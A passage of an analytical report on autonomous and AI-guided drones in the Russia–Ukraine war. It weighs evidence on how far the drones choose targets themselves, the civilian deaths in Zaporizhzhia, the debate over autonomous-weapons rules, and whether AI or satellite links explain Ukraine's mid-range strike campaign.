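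The two could be reconciled if the operator confirms a target, the link drops in the last few hundred metres and the software finishes the attack. A writer could loosely describe that as the drone attacking on its own. However, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War seems to be describing more autonomy than this. In Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, a translated France 24 report, he said the Hornet can "independently select its target" without a connection to the pilot, and he described guidance in the final metres as a separate ability. He also said the precise role of AI was still unclear. The company declined to comment, and the Ukrainian army did not answer France 24's questions.

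It seems most likely that an operator confirms the Hornet's targets while the link works and the software chooses them when the link fails. If so, the software would choose targets most often where jamming is heaviest.

The many videos of Hornet strikes can't show whether Hornets choose targets after losing their radio link. A Hornet blows up on impact, so any footage from its camera must have reached the ground by radio first. Every such video therefore comes from an attack in which the link was working, at least in one direction, for most of the flight. Attacks in which a Hornet chose its target after losing the link would leave no video.

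Accounts of the Bumblebee are similarly unclear. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, reported that soldiers of the Khartiia brigade said it could work with or without a pilot. Given what Schmidt's engineers said about it, "without a pilot" may only mean that nobody steers the drone once a person has designated the target.

Even when an operator confirms the target, they may have little time to think. At 200 km/h, a Hornet covers the 300 to 500 metres between lock-on and impact in about five to nine seconds. Molfar and AIN cite a June 2025 study in which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute warned that operators tend to trust a machine's recommendation over their own judgement, and that faster software leaves them less time to check. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, went further in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield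 AI?* and called the idea of a human in the loop "a nonsensical argument". That seems too strong, because an operator who looks at the picture for five seconds can still notice that a supposed truck is a bus.

### The "Terminator" test

Only one account describes Ukrainian drones killing soldiers whom no person had picked out. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker who supplied the technology, gave the account to *New Scientist* in June 2026, and Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026) relayed the details. A military unit launched ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. They flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets and attacked them. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. The drones had no link to anyone and sent back no video.

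Afterwards, the unit sent piloted drones to look at the area and found that "a couple of soldiers" and one truck had been hit. It concluded that the autonomous drones were responsible. That is plausible, but many other weapons were hitting the same stretch of front.

Kokhanovskyy was not at the test and did not name the unit. He also gave conflicting dates, placing the test two years earlier, which would be 2024, but also during Ukraine's counteroffensive, which was in 2023. He has an interest in showing that the technology works, because he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), and the government is discussing with companies like his whether to relax its rules on autonomy. But admitting to a test in which nobody could have spared a wounded or surrendering soldier is not good publicity.

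He said the test was a one-off and that Ukraine never put the system into wider use. The ministry did not answer *New Scientist*'s questions about it.

The rules are a little unclear. UNITED24 Media reports that they prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target. This is more plausible than Lrytas's report that Ukraine bans AI from the final stage of an attack, which can't be literally right because the ministry recommends and buys terminal guidance. If UNITED24 Media is right, a Hornet that picks its own target after losing the link would break the rules, so either the Hornet does less than Barros and The Insider describe, or the ministry tolerates an exception.

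### Reading autonomy from wreckage

Russia's most autonomous small drone is probably the V2U, which appeared at the front in spring 2025 and closely matches the swarm drone in the Institute's paper. It is about 1.2 metres across, flies for up to an hour at 60 km/h and carries a 2.9-kilogram warhead, according to Trench Art's *Russia's New V2U A.I. Drone Hunts Ukraine's Best Weapons*. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS concluded in April 2026 that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". She based this on Ukrainian examinations of intercepted V2Us, which lacked the parts an operator would need to control them but had enough computing power to run target-recognition software.

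Investigators who open up a wrecked drone first look for antennas and a radio. If there are none, nobody could have steered the drone or approved its target after launch. But a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need a radio either, so they next look for a camera connected to a computer.

A drone's camera may be there only for navigation. Molfar and AIN found that Russia uses a module called Susanin, built around a computer the size of a credit card, to navigate Geran-4s, Geran-5s and Molniyas by camera. American Tomahawk missiles did something similar in the 1980s. A more powerful computer, such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin, suggests that the drone can recognize targets but does not prove it.

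The best evidence that a drone can choose its own targets is readable software that lists the types of object to attack. This shows what the program could do, but investigators would need a log from the drone to learn what the program identified its target as in the last seconds of a flight. A handful of wrecks is also too few to show how often such drones hit the right thing. Nor does the presence of a radio prove that a person chooses the target. The Hornet has antennas in its wings, but if Barros is right, it can choose a target without using them.

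### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone, which looks like a model aeroplane, exploded beside a filling station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, the youngest of them a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets. Kramer reported in the *New York Times* that an experimental AI system had guided the drone. Five days earlier, Lenta, a Russian news site, had reported Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert, as saying that a Molniya had attacked a target without a pilot.

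The forensic evidence is fairly good. According to Meduza's summary of the *Times* report, investigators examined this drone and other Molniyas that had struck the city, and found that they had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Investigators also read unencrypted data on a recovered computer and found images of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object to attack, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Ukrainian officials have an obvious interest in the story, but Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer was its Jetson Orin.

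Many headlines called the drone "fully autonomous", which is a bit misleading. Russian operators had sent it to that particular filling station, and the software's job was to pick an aiming point once it arrived. Its makers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to steer around a nearby building and hit a wall. So people chose to attack a civilian site, and the three deaths resulted from bad flying rather than from software mistaking a person for a tank. Because the drone had no radio link, nobody could call off the attack when a young woman ran across its path.

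Bondar called it the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians. Her April paper had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U, but those people may have been wounded rather than killed.

### How good are the Russian systems?

Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian military technology at the research organisation CNA and is an adjunct fellow at CNAS, told International Policy Digest that early forms of AI autonomy are in use but adapt poorly when conditions change fast. The Lancet that swerved into debris and the Molniya that hit a wall both fit that description.

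Others rate Russia higher. Beskrestnov said in September 2026 that Russia had outperformed Ukraine in using AI-powered drones, according to Gwara Media (2026). In *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, Ben Dubow (2026) argued that Russia lags in large general-purpose models but is becoming a leader in narrow military uses of machine learning.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because much depends on what the drones are attacking. V2Us struck filling stations in Kharkiv in May 2026, as Molniyas later did in Zaporizhzhia. Filling stations don't move, aren't camouflaged and look much alike, so even software that adapts badly can find them. A tank under netting is much harder to find. Mistakes also matter little to Russia if it doesn't mind what else it hits. Molfar and AIN suggest that even a 25% error rate would hardly matter to an attacker with enough cheap drones.

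### Kyiv, December 2026

The evidence about the larger Shahed and Geran drones is more confusing. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* dates the first confirmed Shahed with a camera and an AI module to June 2025. That drone also had a radio control system, so a person may well have chosen its targets. As late as September 2026, Beskrestnov said it was only "a question of time" before Shaheds used AI to identify targets.

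That same month, a Geran-5 flew accurately into a business centre in Kyiv despite the city's jammers. *Very difficult to defeat* (Moroziuk, 2026) reports that a distant pilot steered it by live video, though the strike looked like the work of software. The pilot stayed connected through a mesh network, a chain of radios that pass signals from one to the next, with a second drone circling nearly three kilometres overhead as a relay.

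On 2 December Russia attacked Kyiv and its suburbs in daylight with 29 jet-powered drones, killing nine people and damaging the National Opera House and the German embassy. Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to the president, said Ukraine had jammed both satellite navigation and radio control over the city. He said the drones had fallen back on autonomous guidance and were hitting essentially "anywhere", according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026).

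It isn't clear that the software was choosing targets in any useful sense. Beskrestnov said that a Shahed that loses its remote guidance normally keeps searching for a target until it runs out of fuel, but that Russia used a different program that day. The Financial Times reported his description of an alternative program in which the drone strikes wherever it happens to be. One would expect scattered hits whether the drones recognized targets poorly or not at all. His evidence that day was mainly the pattern of the damage, and distinguishing between the two would require recovered software.

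The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin thinks the raids were partly live tests. According to Kryzhanivska's summary of his argument in *Ukraine Drone Brief* (2026), Russia sent 60 to 65 jet drones at Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours to calibrate their optical guidance, and used residents' footage to check the results. That could be right, since cameras work better by day. But Oleksiy Melnyk of the Razumkov Centre, a Kyiv think tank, had a simpler explanation for the wider campaign. He told the *Financial Times* that Russia had turned on civilians after failing to advance at the front.

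### Should Ukraine wait for rules?

Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups it helped to found, want a treaty requiring meaningful human control over the use of force. Human Rights Watch argued in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that if a weapon chooses whom to kill, it may be impossible to hold the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer responsible. The campaigners also worry that if Ukraine, which has wide international sympathy, normalises such weapons, other countries will find them easier to justify.

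The Zaporizhzhia strike is a weak example of the responsibility gap, because people chose the filling station and can be held responsible for that choice. Kokhanovskyy's test is a better example, because if a Terminator drone had killed a medic, the unit could have said it chose only the area, and the programmer could have said he didn't choose the area.

Ukrainians reply that a country fighting for survival cannot wait for diplomats to agree on rules, especially when its enemy isn't waiting. Hoskins has doubts about human control but accepts much of this argument. "When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible," he told UNITED24 Media.

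This is a strong defence of terminal guidance, which leaves the choice of target to a person. It is a weaker defence of letting software choose, because Ukraine has greatly expanded its AI-guided strikes under rules that forbid software from choosing targets. Necessity might still justify letting software choose for mid-range drones that lose their link far behind the front, where most of the traffic on some roads is military. Russia seems to have already set the precedent with the V2U. The campaigners could answer that Western armies are much more likely to copy Ukraine than Russia, and that foreign companies are already training their models on Ukrainian combat data.

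Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told UNITED24 Media that the rules on autonomous weapons clearly needed "clarity". On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules. Experts have two years, until late 2028, to draft a text, and governments left open whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a slower path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Kakissis (2026) reported in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that Zelensky has warned AI could be leading decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027.

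## Are drones deciding the war, and is AI the reason?

Expert opinion on drones has swung twice since 2022. In the first weeks of the invasion, the Bayraktar TB2 got the most attention. It is a Turkish drone that fires guided missiles and costs several million dollars. Videos of TB2s destroying Russian columns led many commentators to announce a new age of war. Russia's air defences recovered within months, and TB2 strikes became rare.

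For a while after that, sceptics had the stronger case. In *Foreign Affairs* in 2023, Stephen Biddle of Columbia University argued that losses in Ukraine looked much like those of the world wars, because soldiers who face deadlier weapons spread out, dig in and take cover. *Evolution Not Revolution*, a February 2024 report by Stacie Pettyjohn of CNAS, concluded that drones had helped both armies, mostly by finding targets for artillery, but had given neither a lasting advantage. Both views were reasonable at the time, but Ukraine had barely begun to mass-produce FPVs.

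By February 2025 even cautious analysts credited drones with most of the damage. In RUSI's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds attributed 60 to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment to small drones. They also reported that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian FPVs failed to reach their targets, and that most hits on armoured vehicles did not destroy them.

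Most FPV drones fail, but they can still do most of the damage if an army uses enough of them. Michael Kofman estimated in April 2026 that Ukraine was using 6,000 to 8,000 FPVs a day. At the 2025 failure rates, 1,200 to 3,200 of those would reach a target. He also said that it takes 15 or more drones to stop a well-protected armoured vehicle, and often 30 or more to stop a tank. At roughly $500 each, 30 FPVs cost about $15,000, a small fraction of the price of a tank.

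More recent estimates are higher. In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026), Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, credits drone units with over 80% of Russian casualties, though they make up only 20% of Ukraine's forces. His figure is for people and Watling and Reynolds's is for equipment, so the difference between them doesn't show a rise from one year to the next. Both are strong evidence that drones cause most of the losses, even without Fedorov's 95%.

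### Why drones still need artillery and infantry

Zagorodnyuk thinks this is a revolution, in the sense that established ways of fighting have stopped working. He accepts that armies still need artillery and armour but considers this irrelevant because the balance between weapons has changed.

Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, describes a belt about 30 kilometres deep in which Ukrainian drones systematically hunt Russian forces. Ukrainian reconnaissance found 23 Russian tanks within 70 kilometres of the front in the first 24 days of August 2025, compared with 470 on the southern part of the front alone in May 2023.

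Watling objects to relying on drones alone. FPVs don't work in bad weather, soldiers can protect positions against them fairly easily, and their charges are too small for many targets. Most FPV kills happen within three kilometres of Ukraine's forward positions. Howitzers and mortars can fire in a storm or through heavy jamming, and their shells can collapse a dugout that an FPV would hardly damage. Senior officers in Ukrainian drone regiments told him that they used FPVs very inefficiently because they lacked other weapons.

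The most successful units he studied combine these weapons over five to ten days. Drones map the Russian positions while other weapons destroy Russia's reconnaissance drones. Artillery and drones then attack the guns, jammers and drone crews that support the defenders, and bomber drones lay mines on the supply roads. FPVs hit the positions themselves and keep survivors from moving. Just before the assault, the attackers jam the area heavily. This disrupts their own FPVs as well as Russia's, so the infantry rely heavily on unguided artillery when they are most exposed. Finally, the infantry clear the trenches with grenades, supported by tanks and armoured carriers.

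Two commanders told Watling that successful attacks of this kind lose 5 to 10% of the force, compared with up to 50% in failed assaults that did not use these methods. The comparison overstates the method's benefit, because successful attacks usually have lower losses than failed ones. But the sequence explains why drones work best with artillery. Drones find and pin the defenders, while artillery covers the periods when drones cannot fly and destroys targets that drones cannot.

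By mid-2026 more of Ukraine's army seemed to be fighting this way. The RUSI speaker said that Russian pressure had gone from constant to intermittent, and that lower Ukrainian casualties were letting brigades recover their strength. The speaker credited integration more than drones for this. That is a judgement rather than a measurement, but drones alone don't easily explain the recovery, because Ukraine's lead in drones had been shrinking.

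### Drone crews against drone crews

Ukraine began 2025 with large advantages in drones, but Russia improved its tactics and built up its numbers, and by the end of the year the two sides were roughly equal near the front. Kofman described this change in *Update from the Battlefield* (Kofman and Evans, 2026), an April podcast recorded a few weeks after he returned from Ukraine.

According to Hvylya's transcript, Kofman said that most of the fighting is no longer between infantry. Ukraine has perhaps 15 soldiers per kilometre of front, and he has seen nine men hold three positions about 250 metres apart. Each army's drone units, supported by artillery, try to kill or drive back the other's. When one side's drone crews have to retreat, its infantry lose their protection, and the grey zone between the armies shifts.

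If he is right, the share of casualties each weapon causes is a poor guide to what moves the front. A glide bomb that kills a drone crew may matter more than dozens of FPV hits on infantry. Watling found that Russia targeted Ukrainian drone pilots in 2025 with artillery, glide bombs and fibre-optic drones to force the rest to fly from further back.

Kofman nevertheless thought Ukraine was doing "better than expected" in early 2026, for reasons that don't depend on AI. Russia had failed to build up reserves after its losses in 2025, and sneaking soldiers forward alone or in pairs was never likely to produce a breakthrough. Ukraine had also become better at using the drones it had.

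In 2025 Kofman warned of a "donut hole" in Ukraine's drone force. Ukraine could hit almost anything within 30 kilometres of the front, and fixed targets a thousand kilometres away, but little in between, where Russia kept its reserves, depots and command posts. Filling that gap became Ukraine's main effort in 2026, and the case that AI has changed the war is strongest here.

### The campaign against Russian supply lines

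Ukraine had been hitting air defences and depots in this zone for more than a year when it began systematically attacking supply trucks in April 2026. The drone most associated with the campaign is Schmidt's Hornet, a small foam aircraft with a five-kilogram warhead and a range of around 200 kilometres. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's new middle strike drone campaign aims to strangle Russian logistics* gives its price as $5,000, about half The Insider's figure. Neither outlet explains what its figure includes, and a satellite terminal or a spare battery could account for some of the difference.

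In late May Fedorov announced Logistics Lockdown, a programme that gave front-line units an extra five billion hryvnias (around $113 million) for mid-range drones, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces have doubled number of hits over 50 km* (2026). That would buy about 22,000 Hornets at the lower price or a little over 10,000 at the higher one, though units could spend it on other models.

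Hornet use grew to match. A defence source told Rozouvan, writing for the defence publisher Janes, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months to early September, about 110 a day, and that most Hornet strikes used AI guidance and targeting. Her article, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, describes the targets as inside Russia, but most of the published Hornet strikes were in occupied Ukraine, so the source was probably counting strikes in both places.

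The open-source group Tochnyi identified the locations of 55 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in April and 130 in May. These counts can't be compared with the 10,000 Hornet launches to work out how often a Hornet hits, because those launches took place from June to August and were aimed at targets of all kinds. Tochnyi's counts also include strikes by other mid-range drones, and leave out any strike without published footage that analysts could match to a place on a map.

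A strike also doesn't always destroy a truck. Anton Zemlianyi, an analyst in Kyiv, told The Kyiv Independent that his military intelligence sources had counted 125 trucks hit on the main routes, of which over 80, or roughly two in three, were destroyed or burnt.

### Was it a turning point?

*AI drones* (Events in Ukraine, 2026) reports that on 25 May the Institute for the Study of War urged Ukraine to use what it called a "unique and time-constrained window of opportunity", created by the campaign, before Russia found countermeasures. George Barros of the Institute told CEPA, a Washington think tank, that the strikes were degrading Russia's ability to mass forces and support operations at the front.

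Strikes on trucks had visible effects behind Russian lines. On 21 May the Russian-appointed governor of occupied Kherson restricted non-essential traffic on the R-280, the main road from Rostov-on-Don to Crimea. Drivers queued for fuel in Melitopol and Mariupol, and filling stations in Sevastopol ran out of petrol. Ukraine was also bombing Russian refineries, so the truck strikes were probably not the only cause of the shortages.

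Clément Molin, a French open-source analyst who generally favours Ukraine, located more than 1,000 mid-range strikes in the first five months of 2026, but estimated that drones were hitting at most 1 to 5% of the vehicles on key roads. Azov, the Ukrainian corps that led the campaign, hoped to eliminate up to 70% of the cargo traffic.

The published summary doesn't make clear what Molin's 1 to 5% is a percentage of, and how serious the losses are depends on that. If it is the chance of being hit on each trip, a truck making 20 trips would have an 18% chance of being hit at the lower rate and a 64% chance at the higher rate. No supply service could tolerate the higher rate for long. If it is the share of all vehicles hit over several weeks, Russia could probably replace them. Fear of strikes also reduces traffic even when no vehicles are hit, as the restrictions on the R-280 show. But Molin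 found fewer strikes on depots than before, probably because Russia had already adapted by splitting them into smaller ones.

Russia's advance slowed between December 2025 and May 2026. Russian forces took about 15 square kilometres a day in December, according to RBC-Ukraine. OSW (2026), a Warsaw research institute, cites figures from the Ukrainian mapping group DeepState that work out at 5.6 square kilometres a day from January to April and 1.2 a day in the first 18 days of May. RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026) reports that Russia lost more ground than it gained in May as a whole, for the first time in years.

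Much of the slowdown came before April, so its timing only partly supports the idea that the truck campaign caused it. Earlier mid-range strikes on air defences and command posts may have contributed, but so did the weather and Russia's lack of reserves. The maps are also imprecise. Kofman noted that DeepState showed a Russian gain of about 160 square kilometres in March while a Finnish group showed only 25, because so much of the front is grey zone. A stronger argument for the campaign's effect is that Russia's advance normally speeds up in spring but did not this time. OSW thought this might reflect the attacks on Russia's rear.

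Meduza's military analysts doubted that any of this would end the war. Their *Panic in the rear* recounts two Ukrainian attacks, near Kupiansk and on the border of the Zaporizhzhia and Dnipropetrovsk regions, that gained about ten kilometres before Russian reserves arrived. Russia also stalled after taking Pokrovsk, where it combined drones closely with infantry and advanced up to 15 kilometres. Ryan O'Leary, an American who runs a Ukrainian drone unit, had long called for strikes on supply lines, but he too worried that the strikes would be meaningless unless infantry could advance behind them.

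Ukraine did advance over the summer, retaking at least 277 square kilometres around Lyman, according to *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026). This is a real success, and better than a reader might expect from Meduza's examples. But the area would fit in a square 17 kilometres across, and is about two-fifths of what Russia gained between January and April.

Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, probably judged the campaign correctly in the spring. He expected it to have "some effect" on Russian offensives, but said that its overall impact was unclear and that much depended on how Russia responded.

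### AI or the satellite link?

Ukraine's mid-range drone crews got AI guidance, satellite connections and a large supply of cheap drones at almost the same time, so the growth in strikes alone is not enough to determine how much AI contributed.

The deputy commander for drones in a Hornet unit near Pokrovsk, call sign Chicago, told NV in *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front* that the unit now makes as many successful strikes in a day as it used to make in a week. He credited the Hornet's AI, price and availability. But he would not attribute the improvement to one drone, because crews had also gained experience, worked more closely with intelligence and made decisions faster.

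If AI guidance raised the Hornet's hit rate by between 1.6 and 4 times, roughly the range of the FPV estimates, it would explain only part of the sevenfold increase in strikes. The unit would still need to have launched about 1.75 to 4.4 times as many drones, or improved in some other way. More launches would fit Chicago's description, in which earlier Ukrainian mid-range drones were so scarce that crews spent days planning a single launch, whereas a Hornet crew can send up the next drone as soon as one hits.

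The satellite link matters at least as much for finding targets. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, lets a crew see through a drone's camera from 100 kilometres away. Lee said that Azov had the idea to put Starlink on the Hornet, and that this greatly increased the drone's range and resistance to jamming. Dimko Zhluktenko, who leads a Ukrainian surveillance drone team, told CEPA that many mid-range drones now use satellites as a main or backup link, which lets people pilot them "directly into the target".

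Some of the pilots Watling interviewed in August 2025 would have preferred to keep their video link rather than rely on terminal guidance. One commander said his pilots "would never use pixel lock", a simple form of such guidance, if they could keep their video, because it made them much less effective against most targets. Watling also found that units had a low opinion of mid-range drones, which rarely succeeded and were easy to shoot down. Mid-range drones have performed better in the 2026 campaign, but the ones he described navigated without a pilot, so the improvement may owe as much to adding a pilot as to adding AI.

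Russia's experience supports this. *Can Starlink block Russian drones?* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that Russian forces had experimented with Starlink on drones since at least 2024 and were using it in large numbers by January 2026. Rubikon, Russia's leading drone unit, used it to hit moving vehicles on the supply road between Pokrovsk and Dnipro. In February, SpaceX blocked the unauthorised terminals at Ukraine's request, which ended the experiment, according to Meduza. Russia switched to chains of radio relays but could not reliably guide drones through the last few hundred metres, and autonomous guidance made its Lancet drones less accurate against moving, camouflaged targets. So people with a good satellite link could hit moving vehicles without AI, and Russia's AI could not make up for losing that link, though Ukraine's AI may be better.

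In October 2026, Ukrainian drones using Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began to lose their connection above 160 km/h, about half the usual speed of some models. *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (Myronyshena, 2026) cites two Ukrainian military sources who said the limit had caused extremely high drone losses on some mid-range missions and forced the army to cancel others. A drone flying at half speed spends twice as long within range of Russian guns. Earlier in November, Kryzhanivska had reported that the limits also covered Ukrainian-held territory, so they may have changed during the month. According to Zelensky, SpaceX denied imposing any limits.

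Limiting the pilots' connection forces the army to cancel missions, which shows that the AI cannot do the whole job. RSIS argues that autonomous guidance removes the need for a link, but this is true only once the drone has a target. Someone usually has to find the target first, and finding a truck on a road 100 kilometres away requires a link through a satellite or a chain of relays.

The evidence has gaps. The sources named the FP-2, a much larger Ukrainian drone, as one of those affected, but did not mention the Hornet. A photograph in Militarnyi's *New Starshield Restrictions in Ukraine Complicate Russian Drone Interceptions* (2026) shows that some Hornets carry Starlink, and at 200 km/h they would exceed the limit. Andrii Biletskyi, whose corps led the Lyman operation, said in October that the Starlink changes had affected military operations only briefly. Drones can also attack fixed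 targets without a pilot. A Russian security source told the state news agency Tass in September that most Ukrainian drones striking Russia follow programmed routes, and that people still control some of those sent at the most valuable targets.

Ukraine's requests show how much it values Starlink. In the summer it was seeking President Trump's help to get permission to use the service for strikes inside Russia, according to Mascaro, Madhani and Binkley (2026), in *Moscow views SpaceX's Starlink as a grave threat*. After the speed limits began, a major Ukrainian arms maker started to reconsider its dependence on Starlink, but Altman (2026), in *Major Ukrainian Arms Maker Rethinking Future Reliance On Starlink*, found that every alternative had massive drawbacks. A drone that could reliably search a road for trucks without a connection would offer a way out of this dependence, so Ukraine would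 have every reason to use it.
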